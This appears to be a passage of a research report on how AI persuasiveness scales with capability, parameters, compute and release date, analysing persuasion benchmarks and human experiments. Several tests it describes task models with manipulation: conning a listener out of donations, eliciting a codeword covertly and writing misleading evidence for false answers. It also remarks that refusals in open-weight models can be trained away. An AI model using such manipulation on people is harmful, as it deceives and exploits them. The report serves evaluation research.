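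Picture recognition has little to do with a text conversation about immigration, so an index that includes it could misplace a model on an axis for persuasion scaling. A component can also matter more for a particular task than its small share of the benchmark variation suggests. When Ruan and colleagues predicted performance on three-digit subtraction, the third component had a coefficient of 39.6 and the first had 6.0. The difference is partly because the third component varies less between models, but predictions across their tasks were most reliable with three components.

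Estimating a second component for a persuasion plot probably requires more models than any existing experiment has tested. A smaller study can check whether one developer's models all lie above the line, which would suggest either an ability that the score doesn't measure or a difference in post-training. It could also base its score only on preselected tests of language, knowledge and instruction-following. But few standard benchmarks measure whether a model can respond to what a doubtful person has just said, so even that score could leave out an ability that persuasion depends on.

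## How closely persuasiveness follows general capability

A capability score is a useful scale axis for persuasion only if more capable models are more persuasive. In the broadest comparison, Dementaviciute and colleagues ran nine published persuasion tests on the same fifteen models in 2026. The models range from Llama-3.2-3B, a small open-weight model from 2024, to the frontier models Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All nine tests are automated and involve no human listeners.

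### Nine tests on fifteen models

The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini as the listener to be persuaded in seven of the nine tests, and GPT-4o as the judge in three. Five tests involve rational persuasion, which a model can do openly with arguments and evidence. The other four involve manipulation, because the model can succeed only by deceiving or exploiting the listener. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between scores on each test and the models' general capability.

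| Test | What the model has to do | Type | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | Rational | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments for a speech | Rational | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Get a simulated person to plan to eat less meat | Rational | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | Rational | 0.58 |
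| Benign Request | Talk a resisting listener into a harmless request | Rational | 0.50 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the listener to say a secret codeword without noticing | Manipulation | 0.58 |
| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | Manipulation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Write misleading evidence for a false answer | Manipulation | −0.57 |
| Mislead Debate | Argue for a wrong answer in a three-way debate | Manipulation | Not calculated |

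The tests have different units. MakeMePay counts dollars, for example, while MakeMeSay counts wins. Dementaviciute and colleagues therefore compared the order in which each test ranks the models, using Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two tests give the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For fifteen models without ties,

ρ = 1 − (sum of squared differences in rank) ÷ 560

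The average correlation between any two of the eight reliable tests was 0.25. At that value, a model's rank typically differs by about five places out of fifteen from one test to another. Seven models came first on at least one of the nine tests.

Measurement noise explains little of this. The researchers split each test's items in half at random and checked whether the two halves gave the models similar scores. Reliability was between 0.82 and 0.99 for eight tests. Mislead Debate reached only 0.74, so they left it out of most of the analysis. Its lower reliability apparently came largely from a 512-token limit on each message. Correcting for the remaining noise raised the average correlation only to 0.29. The choice of models matters more, giving the average correlation an interval from 0.00 to 0.50.

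Most of the agreement comes from the weaker models, which rank near the bottom on nearly every test. The average correlation was 0.35 among the ten models that the researchers ran on their own machines and 0.00 among the five frontier models. Five models are too few for a precise estimate, but regulators care most about these models, and which of them looks most persuasive may depend largely on the choice of test.

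### The capability check

The correlations in the table come from a check that Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, developed for safety benchmarks. They were worried that a developer could train a larger model, see its score on a "safety" benchmark rise, and present ordinary progress in capability as progress in safety. Their check has three steps:

1. Combine the models' results on general benchmarks into one capability score, using the first principal component.
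2. Arrange each safety benchmark so that a higher score means a safer model.
3. Calculate the rank correlation between the two scores across models.

A high correlation with general capability means the benchmark mostly measures that capability. A negative one means models become less safe as they become more capable. Ren and colleagues count anything below 0.4 as low, but they warn that a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good, because random numbers would also have one.

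For comparison, the general benchmarks in the study correlated with one another at 0.68 on average. MT-Bench, a conversation test that researchers often use to measure alignment with human preferences, correlated with capability at 0.79. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a post about the study, around half of the safety benchmarks correlated highly with capability.

Dementaviciute and colleagues checked how closely persuasion test results correlate with general capability, which they measured with a combined score from MMLU-Pro and IFEval. A high correlation means that the persuasion test adds little to what the benchmarks already show, though this isn't a fault, since persuading someone probably does take knowledge and reasoning. The ranking of models on Subjective Opinion is closer to their ranking by capability score than to their ranking on any other persuasion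 test.

The other correlations are less certain. With fifteen models, a random ordering gives a correlation between −0.52 and 0.52 in 95% of cases, so the 0.50 for Benign Request could be chance. The published p-values also don't correct for there being eight tests. After a strict correction, only Subjective Opinion stays significant.

The researchers also checked whether the tests still agree after removing the part of each ranking that capability predicts. For two tests a and b and the capability score c, the partial correlation is

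(ρ_ab − ρ_ac × ρ_bc) ÷ √((1 − ρ_ac²) × (1 − ρ_bc²))

The Subjective Opinion and Reduce Meat tests have a correlation of 0.56. Their correlations with capability are 0.90 and 0.63, and if capability were the only link between the tests, their correlation would be the product of these, 0.57. Capability therefore accounts for all of their agreement, and the partial correlation after controlling for it is −0.01. The same control raises the correlation between False Claim and Reduce Meat from −0.11 to 0.39, because capability correlates negatively with False Claim and positively with Reduce Meat.

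Across all pairs, the average falls from 0.25 to 0.15, so capability accounts for about 40% of an already small agreement. The true share may be higher, since two benchmarks can't measure every part of general capability.

### Willingness and ability

Most of the rational-persuasion tests follow capability and most of the manipulation tests don't. Dementaviciute and colleagues suggest that this is because every score combines two things, the model's ability to persuade and its willingness to try. Roughly,

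score = share of attempts in which the model argues as asked × success rate in those attempts

Models rarely refuse the rational tasks, so those scores mostly reflect ability, but some of the more capable models refuse to manipulate. Claude Fable 5.1 was among the top two models on four of the five rational tests and among the bottom two on all three reliable manipulation tests. It refused every game of MakeMeSay and, like OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, nearly every round of MakeMePay.

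The researchers scored a refusal as zero. When they excluded refusals and empty replies instead, the average correlation between tests rose from 0.25 to 0.34, which they describe as refusals lowering agreement by about a quarter. Direct refusals account for only about an eighth of the disagreement, since excluding them reduced the shortfall from a perfect correlation of 1 from 0.75 to 0.66. More than half of the rise in correlation came from Claude Fable 5.1's refusal to play MakeMeSay, so one developer's decision can noticeably change the result.

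These figures miss indirect refusals, where a model appears to do the task but doesn't. GPT-5.6 Sol almost never refused False Claim outright, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the false claim instead of supporting it. When it supported the claim, it persuaded the listener 91% of the time, versus 63% for the median model. If its corrections never persuaded anyone of the false claim, its overall score would be about 0.36 × 0.91, or 33%. A model with the median success rate that always supported the claim would score 63% and look nearly twice as persuasive.

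Scores on the False Claim task correlate negatively with capability because more capable models declined the task more often, directly or indirectly (a correlation of 0.76). When the researchers counted only the paragraphs that supported the false claim, more capable models scored higher, and the task's average correlation with the other reliable tests rose from −0.26 to 0.38. This method probably overstates the ability of the models that decline most, because they may have supported only the claims that were easiest to defend.

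The split between rational persuasion and manipulation has exceptions. MakeMeSay is a manipulation test, yet its scores correlate with capability at 0.58, even with Claude Fable 5.1 scoring zero. The researchers tried eighteen ways of grouping the tests, and none was statistically significant after correcting for the number tried. The evidence for willingness is stronger where they measured refusals directly, as in False Claim.

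A capability axis suits a scaling plot of persuasive ability better than one of how released models behave. A developer can measure ability by testing a model before its final safety training. Outsiders can test only the released version, where a low manipulation score may reflect good safeguards rather than low ability. A low score is less reassuring for an open-weight model, because anyone who downloads it can try to train the refusals away.

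Willingness probably matters less in the political experiments on people, where the models openly argue for ordinary policy positions. Subjective Opinion is the automated test most like those experiments and the one that follows capability most closely, with a correlation of 0.90. Whether that correlation holds for people depends on how well GPT-4.1-mini stands in for them.

### What simulated listeners can show

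Simulated listeners allow some comparisons that would be too expensive or unethical with people. For example, it would be wrong to attempt thousands of frauds on volunteers to find out which model is most effective at fraud. Refusals are also easy to study this way, because they are the persuading model's behavior and can be observed without a human audience.

The size of a simulated effect is much less meaningful, because it can depend more on the listening model than on the persuader. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (Cheng and You, 2025) measured how far a persuading model moved a listening model on a seven-point scale. With one message, DeepSeek-R1 moved Llama-3.1-8B by 0.23 points on average, Qwen2.5-7B by 0.71 and Mistral-7B by 1.48. An untrained Llama model with 3 billion parameters moved Mistral-7B by 1.21, about five times as far as the much larger DeepSeek-R1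 moved Llama-3.1-8B.

Which listener model was hardest to persuade depended on the set-up. It was Llama-3.1-8B with one message, but Qwen2.5-7B over three rounds.

Rankings of persuaders are more stable. Dementaviciute and colleagues repeated two of their tests with a Claude model as the listener, and the new rankings correlated with the old ones at 0.77 and 0.83. But both listeners are language models trained on similar text, so they may share preferences that people don't have. A language model may also be easier to persuade with a well-organised argument, since it has no political identity to defend and can't get bored.

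Direct checks against people have given mixed results. Cheng and You asked 45 people to judge the listener's changes of stance in 149 transcripts, and the readers found them mostly reasonable in direction and size. This supports the plausibility of one pair of models, but it doesn't show that the readers would have changed their own minds. For the Rationale test, GPT-4o agreed with 77% of human verdicts on which of two texts was more persuasive, but these verdicts are also judgements about arguments rather than changes in attitude. Singh and colleagues found that language models were barely better than chance at simulating the outcomes of persuasion.

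Only an experiment on people can show how closely persuasiveness follows general capability, and none of the main ones has used a capability score. Hackenburg and colleagues used parameter count and then pre-training compute, and their 2026 comparison with expert humans has no scale axis. The correlations between persuasion and capability scores therefore come from automated tests, and nobody yet knows how many points people's attitudes shift for a given rise in capability.

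### Prediction without explanation

Even if such an experiment found a close fit, it might explain very little. In a persuasion experiment, a model has to follow an instruction to argue for a position, and it needs to know something about the issue to do that well. MMLU-Pro measures knowledge and reasoning, and IFEval measures whether a model follows instructions. If general capability is partly the ability to write coherent, informed argument on request, then a correlation with persuasiveness may only show that models with this ability are more persuasive than models without it.

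The single-message experiment gives this objection some support, since the slope for model size shrank towards zero after Hackenburg and colleagues adjusted for task completion. The nine automated tests can't show which part of capability matters, because MMLU-Pro and IFEval rank the fifteen models in much the same order (a correlation of 0.87), and scores on most of the persuasion tests correlate about equally with both.

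The objection matters most to someone asking what causes persuasion. If capability helps only with task completion, its benefit should level off, but if it helps models find better arguments or answer objections, the benefit could continue. The close fit between capability and persuasiveness among today's models is compatible with both explanations, which imply very different forecasts.

A safety team choosing which models to test may only need a measure that identifies the persuasive ones, even if it doesn't explain why they are persuasive. Automated tests suggest that general capability separates weak persuaders from strong ones when the task is open argument.

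General capability is a much worse guide to how the best models rank in persuasiveness. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1 have capability scores of 1.15, 1.10 and 1.08, and their MMLU-Pro results are within three questions of one another out of 300. A team could use these scores to decide that all three need testing, but not to decide which to test first. Harder benchmarks would spread the models out, but not necessarily in order of persuasiveness.

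Capability also fails to predict persuasiveness if training changes how persuasive a model is without a matching change in its capability. Training a model to refuse requests is one example. Another could be training it to pack more facts into its replies, which might barely change its benchmark scores.

### The number of claims in a conversation

Hackenburg and colleagues found a predictor of persuasion in the conversation itself, the number of fact-checkable claims the persuader makes. In their 2025 experiments, they used GPT-4o to count the claims, and on a sample of 198 messages its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of professional fact-checkers. Across the eight persuasion strategies, each additional claim was associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38).

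They then estimated how much of the variation in persuasion across all conditions was associated with the number of claims. A condition is a particular combination of study, model, post-training, prompt and personalisation.

1. A machine-learning model predicts the average number of claims in each condition.
2. A regression uses that prediction, along with each participant's earlier attitude and the study, to predict the participant's attitude after the conversation.
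3. The researchers compare its R² with that of two other regressions. One leaves out the claims. The other adds the best available prediction of attitude change in each condition, which sets an upper bound.

In effect,

share explained = (R² with claims − R² without) ÷ (upper-bound R² − R² without)

In a made-up example where R² is 0.700 without claims, 0.711 with them and 0.725 at the upper bound, claims explain 0.011 ÷ 0.025, or 44%. The actual estimate was also 44%, and 75% for developer post-trained models alone. These percentages are shares of the difference between conditions, so they don't show how much claim counts explain why one person changes their mind and another doesn't.

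In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues plotted the average persuasive effect in 13 conditions, some with human persuaders and some with AI, against the logarithm of the number of claims. One line fit the human and AI conditions about equally well, with an overall R² of 0.89. This R² isn't comparable with the 44% because it comes from a different calculation on only 13 averages. When the researchers adjusted for the number of claims in individual conversations, the AI's advantage over humans was no longer statistically significant.

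The number of claims seems to matter more than their accuracy. Counting only the accurate claims lowered R² from 0.89 to 0.75. In one condition of the 2025 experiments, the researchers told Llama3.1-405B to use fabricated information. It made slightly more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive, so false claims don't seem to have a special advantage.

The strongest evidence that claims matter comes from the 2026 study, in which one AI had to match human debaters' message length and speed. Under these limits, it made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its persuasive effect fell by 4.2 points. At 0.30 points per claim, making 25 fewer claims should have reduced the effect by 7.5 points. The studies used different models and issues, but the smaller drop suggests that each additional claim adds less than the one before, as the logarithmic axis also implies.

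### Why claim counts aren't a scale axis

Despite its close fit, the number of claims is a poor choice for the horizontal axis because it varies between conversations with the same model. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made far more claims when the prompt asked for facts, so it has no single position on such an axis. The count also isn't available until the model has had the conversations. A safety team could count claims in cheap simulated chats and use the result to choose models for testing, but it would have to keep the prompt and reply length the same for every model.

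The number of claims a model makes is better understood as a possible mechanism by which its scale or training affects people. If larger models persuade partly by making more claims, adjusting for the number of claims removes part of the effect of scale, just as adjusting for task completion does.

The number of claims can't fully explain persuasiveness. In the 2025 experiments, the reward model's 2.3-point gain for the chat-tuned Llama models came with only 1.15 extra claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, these would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the gain must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or better timing.

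Nobody has yet varied the number of claims alone. A prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone and the structure of its argument, and the slowed-down AI wrote shorter messages as well as making fewer claims. Hackenburg and colleagues can't say why more claims would help. Each one might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the argument that suits a particular person, or people might take the number of claims as a sign of a strong case. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite earlier work in which information-dense conversations were less effective at getting people to take political action, so the effect may not extend to behaviour.

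A direct test would randomly assign people to talk with one model that makes two, four or eight claims per reply, with reply length and speed held constant. Another group could read the same two claims reworded several times, which would help separate the effect of new information from the impression made by a long list. To test the effect of scale, researchers could give a small model and a large one the same list of claims to use. If the large model's advantage disappeared, it would come from having more or better claims. If the advantage remained, the large model would be doing something else better, such as choosing when to use a claim or responding to what the person had just written.

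## The same models on four axes

In Study 1 of the conversation experiments, ten chat-tuned models argued about the same ten issues, so parameter count and training compute can be compared directly. The table combines model sizes and results from Hackenburg and colleagues' paper and supplement. The numbers in brackets rank the ten models from smallest to largest.

| Model | Parameters | Compute (FLOP) | Persuasive effect (points) | Margin of error |
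|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-0.5B | 0.5 billion (1) | 7.2 × 10²¹ (1) | 1.24 (1) | 1.3 |
| Qwen1.5-1.8B | 1.8 billion (2) | 2.6 × 10²² (2) | 1.68 (2) | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 4 billion (3) | 5.8 × 10²² (3) | 3.07 (3) | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B | 7 billion (4) | 1.7 × 10²³ (4) | 5.44 (6) | 1.0 |
| Llama3-8B | 8 billion (5) | 7.2 × 10²³ (6) | 5.24 (5) | 1.0 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 14 billion (6) | 3.4 × 10²³ (5) | 4.89 (4) | 1.0 |
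| Qwen1.5-32B | 32 billion (7) | 7.7 × 10²³ (7) | 7.35 (8) | 1.1 |
| Llama3-70B | 70 billion (8) | 6.3 × 10²⁴ (9) | 7.95 (9) | 1.2 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 72 billion (9) | 1.3 × 10²⁴ (8) | 6.26 (7) | 1.1 |
| Llama3-405B | 405 billion (10) | 3.6 × 10²⁵ (10) | 8.70 (10) | 0.6 |

Six of the ten models have the same rank by parameters and by compute, and the other four form two pairs that swap places. Llama3-8B has 43% fewer parameters than Qwen1.5-14B but was trained with 2.1 times as much compute, so it ranks higher by compute, nearly as high as Qwen1.5-32B. The supplement describes the Llama models as Llama 3.1, for which the Study 2 entries give 15.6 trillion training tokens instead of 15 trillion. That count would put Llama3-8B's compute within 3% of Qwen1.5-32B's.

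Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, the other pair, are nearly the same size. But Meta trained Llama3-70B with 4.9 times as much compute, which puts the two models 0.7 orders of magnitude apart on a compute axis.

Release date separates these models poorly, because Alibaba released small and large ones together.

### Why the Qwen models can't separate the two axes

Training compute is about 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so

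log₁₀(compute) = log₁₀(6) + log₁₀(N) + log₁₀(D)

If D were the same for every model, switching from parameters to compute would move every point the same distance to the right. The order of the models, the slope and the scatter around the line would stay the same, so no study could show which axis was better, however many participants it had.

The seven Qwen models come close to this. The largest has 144 times as many parameters as the smallest, while their token counts differ by at most a factor of 1.7. The correlation between the logarithms of parameter count and training compute is 0.994.

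The number of training tokens changes only twice across the Qwen models. It rises from 2.4 to 4 trillion between the 4- and 7-billion-parameter models, and persuasiveness rises by 2.4 points. Between the 32- and 72-billion-parameter models it falls from 4 to 3 trillion, and persuasiveness falls by 1.1 points, even though the larger model has more parameters and used more training compute. Both changes are what you would expect if the amount of training text matters. But the 7-billion-parameter model also has 75% more parameters than the 4-billion one, and the 1.1-point drop is within its margin of error of 1.6 points.

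The three Llama models don't help separate the axes on their own either, because they all have the same token count. Only comparisons between Qwen and Llama models can separate the axes to any useful degree, because about 93% of the variance in the logarithm of token count is between the two families rather than within them.

This makes it hard to attribute any difference to the amount of text. Meta and Alibaba also used different text and network designs, which could explain an advantage for either developer. Comparing models within families, as Hackenburg and colleagues did in the single-message experiment, reduces this problem but discards most of the variation needed to choose between parameters and compute as the axis.

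### How well each axis fits

An unweighted line through the ten models has a slope of 2.8 points per tenfold increase in parameters, with an R² of 0.89. The slope against compute is 2.2 points per tenfold increase, with an R² of 0.91. The published slope for chat-tuned models is lower, at 1.83, because its fit gives more weight to precise estimates and includes Study 2. The rank correlation with persuasive effect is 0.92 for parameters and 0.95 for compute.

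Compute also predicts left-out models slightly better. A line fitted to the other nine models predicts each model's effect with an average error of 0.70 points using compute and 0.90 using parameters. But 92% of this advantage comes from Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B, which sit at almost the same point on a parameter axis, so the line passes between them and misses both.

The next table shows the model pairs for which the two axes' predictions differ most clearly. The predictions use the slopes of 2.8 and 2.2. Each gap is the first model's persuasive effect minus the second's, in percentage points.

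| Pair | Gap predicted from parameters | Gap predicted from compute | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-70B and Qwen1.5-72B | 0.0 | 1.5 | 1.7 ± 1.6 |
| Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-7B | 0.2 | 1.4 | −0.2 ± 1.4 |
| Qwen1.5-32B and Llama3-8B | 1.7 | 0.1 | 2.1 ± 1.5 |
| Llama3-8B and Qwen1.5-14B | −0.7 | 0.7 | 0.4 ± 1.4 |

The first pair favours compute, and the second and third favour parameters. The fourth is slightly closer to the compute prediction but is compatible with both. Llama3-8B appears in three of the four pairs, so an error in its estimate would affect all three. If its true effect were 1 point higher, which is about its margin of error, the second pair would be roughly neutral, the third would favour parameters only slightly, and the fourth would favour compute.

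A fit with a separate slope for each quantity uses all ten models at once:

persuasive effect = a + b × log₁₀(N) + c × log₁₀(D)

A parameter axis assumes that c is zero, so extra text makes no difference. A compute axis assumes that b and c are equal, so a tenfold increase in text has the same effect as a tenfold increase in parameters. The least-squares estimates are 2.4 for b, with a 95% interval from 1.4 to 3.4, and 1.5 for c, with an interval from −1.0 to 4.0. The interval for c includes both zero and 2.4, so the results from these models are consistent with either axis. The best estimate is in between, with text mattering somewhat less than parameters.

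This agrees with the prediction of Hoffmann and colleagues' loss formula for models trained on a lot of text relative to their size, but it is weak support because c mostly reflects the difference between Meta's models and Alibaba's.

### Four frontier models

The four models in Study 3 have no disclosed parameter counts, so a parameter axis can't include them. The table lists them in order of persuasive effect, with their positions on the other three axes. The capability scores use Ho and colleagues' ability scale, and a score may exist even where a cell is blank.

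| Model | Estimated compute (FLOP) | Release date | Capability score | Persuasive effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 6 August 2024 | | 8.62 |
| Grok-3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 17 February 2025 (announcement) or 9 April 2025 (API) | | 9.05 |
| GPT-4.5 | 2.1 × 10²⁶ | 27 February 2025 | 2.09 | 10.51 |
| GPT-4o, March 2025 version | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 27 March 2025 | | 11.76 |

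Four models form six pairs. An axis ranks a pair correctly if the model further to the right is also more persuasive. Compute ranks two pairs correctly and three incorrectly. The sixth pair is a tie between the two versions of GPT-4o, which were the least and most persuasive of the four models. Grok-3 is furthest right on the compute axis but came third in persuasiveness.

The compute estimates are uncertain. The supplement contains an older figure for GPT-4o of 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, four times the figure in the main table, based on an assumed 1.7 trillion parameters and 15 trillion tokens. With the older figure, GPT-4.5 would have 1.4 times the compute of GPT-4o instead of 5.5 times, but the order would stay the same.

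Release date ranks all six pairs correctly if Grok-3 is dated by its announcement. If it is dated by its API release instead, Grok-3 becomes the newest of the four models, and release date misranks two pairs because GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o are older than Grok-3 but more persuasive. The API date is arguably the better choice for an automated experiment. Study 3 began on 17 April 2025, eight days after xAI opened the API.

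The perfect match isn't strong evidence for release date. Four models can appear in 24 orders, so an axis unrelated to persuasion would match their order of persuasiveness about 4% of the time. Trying several axes and several definitions of release date makes a lucky match more likely. Grok-3's announcement and the releases of GPT-4.5 and the March GPT-4o also fall within 38 days. Announcing Grok-3 two weeks later would have broken the match without changing any of the models.

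The persuasion order is only partly certain. The March GPT-4o was 1.26 points more persuasive than GPT-4.5, with an interval from 0.40 to 2.12, so the order of the top two is fairly secure. Grok-3's lead over the August GPT-4o is 0.4 points, with a margin of error of about 1.1. The estimate for Grok-3 is less precise because Hackenburg and colleagues had 974 participants talk to its standard version, compared with about 2,600 for each of the other three models.

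A capability axis would match the persuasion order only if the March GPT-4o scored above GPT-4.5's 2.09, Grok-3 scored below 2.09, and the August GPT-4o scored lowest. Scores for the two versions of GPT-4o would be the most informative, because their compute is assumed to be the same. If their scores were also close, general capability, like compute, would not account for the 3-point difference in persuasion between them.

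Even a good match on every axis couldn't show which quantity matters, because, as Hackenburg and colleagues warn, these models also differ in post-training.

### An experiment with matched models

To separate the effects of parameters and compute, researchers need models that match on one and differ on the other. Four models would be enough, with two sizes each trained on two amounts of text. They should have the same network design, training text from the same source and identical chat tuning.

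The table gives each model's predicted gain in persuasive effect over the first model, by axis, using the slopes from the ten chat-tuned models. The last column gives the part of the pre-training loss that more parameters or text could remove, relative to the first model, calculated from the loss formula with the same round values as before.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Gain predicted from parameters | Gain predicted from compute | Removable loss |
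|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²³ | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 8 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²³ | 0 | 1.3 | 0.91 |
| 32 billion parameters, 4 trillion tokens | 7.7 × 10²³ | 1.7 | 1.3 | 0.71 |
| 32 billion parameters, 16 trillion tokens | 3.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.7 | 2.6 | 0.62 |

The second and third models take the same compute to train, so they should be equally persuasive if compute is the right axis. If parameter count is the right axis, the first and second should be equally persuasive, and the third should beat both by 1.7 points. If persuasion follows pre-training loss, the third should be the most persuasive and the second a little better than the first. In that case, a plot against predicted loss would work better than one against compute or parameter count.

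The standard errors in Study 1 imply that individual attitudes varied by about 16 points after adjusting for earlier answers. With that much variation, researchers would need about 2,400 participants per model for an 80% chance of detecting a 1.3-point gap. Testing all four models would require about 9,600 people, a third of the number in Study 1.

Training the models would be the expensive part, taking about 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, or 13% of the compute for Llama3-405B. Dividing every parameter and token count by four would cut the total to a sixteenth. But the smallest model would then take about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP, which is between the compute for Qwen1.5-0.5B and Qwen1.5-1.8B. Those two moved people by less than 2 points, so the experiment might mostly measure whether the model could hold a conversation.

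Saving copies of a model partway through one long training run would take less compute than training a separate model for each token count. However, developers usually shrink the adjustments to the parameters towards the end of training, which improves the finished model. A copy saved at 4 trillion tokens would miss that stage and could perform worse than a model whose training was planned to end there.

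Researchers could run a rougher test on existing models, with no training beyond chat tuning. Qwen1.5-72B and Qwen2-72B are about the same size but were trained on different amounts of text. Researchers could give both the same chat tuning and compare how persuasive they are. A difference would show that parameter count alone doesn't determine persuasiveness, though it could come from better text or training methods as well as from more text.

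The same approach works for the other two axes. To test release date, researchers could identically tune an older and a newer pre-trained model with about equal compute. Any gain in persuasiveness for the newer model would come from better data, design or training methods. To separate capability from compute, they could start from one pre-trained model and give one copy extra training in maths and programming. The copy's benchmark scores should rise while its pre-training compute stays the same. If it became no more persuasive than the original, a capability score that relied on those benchmarks would overstate its persuasiveness.
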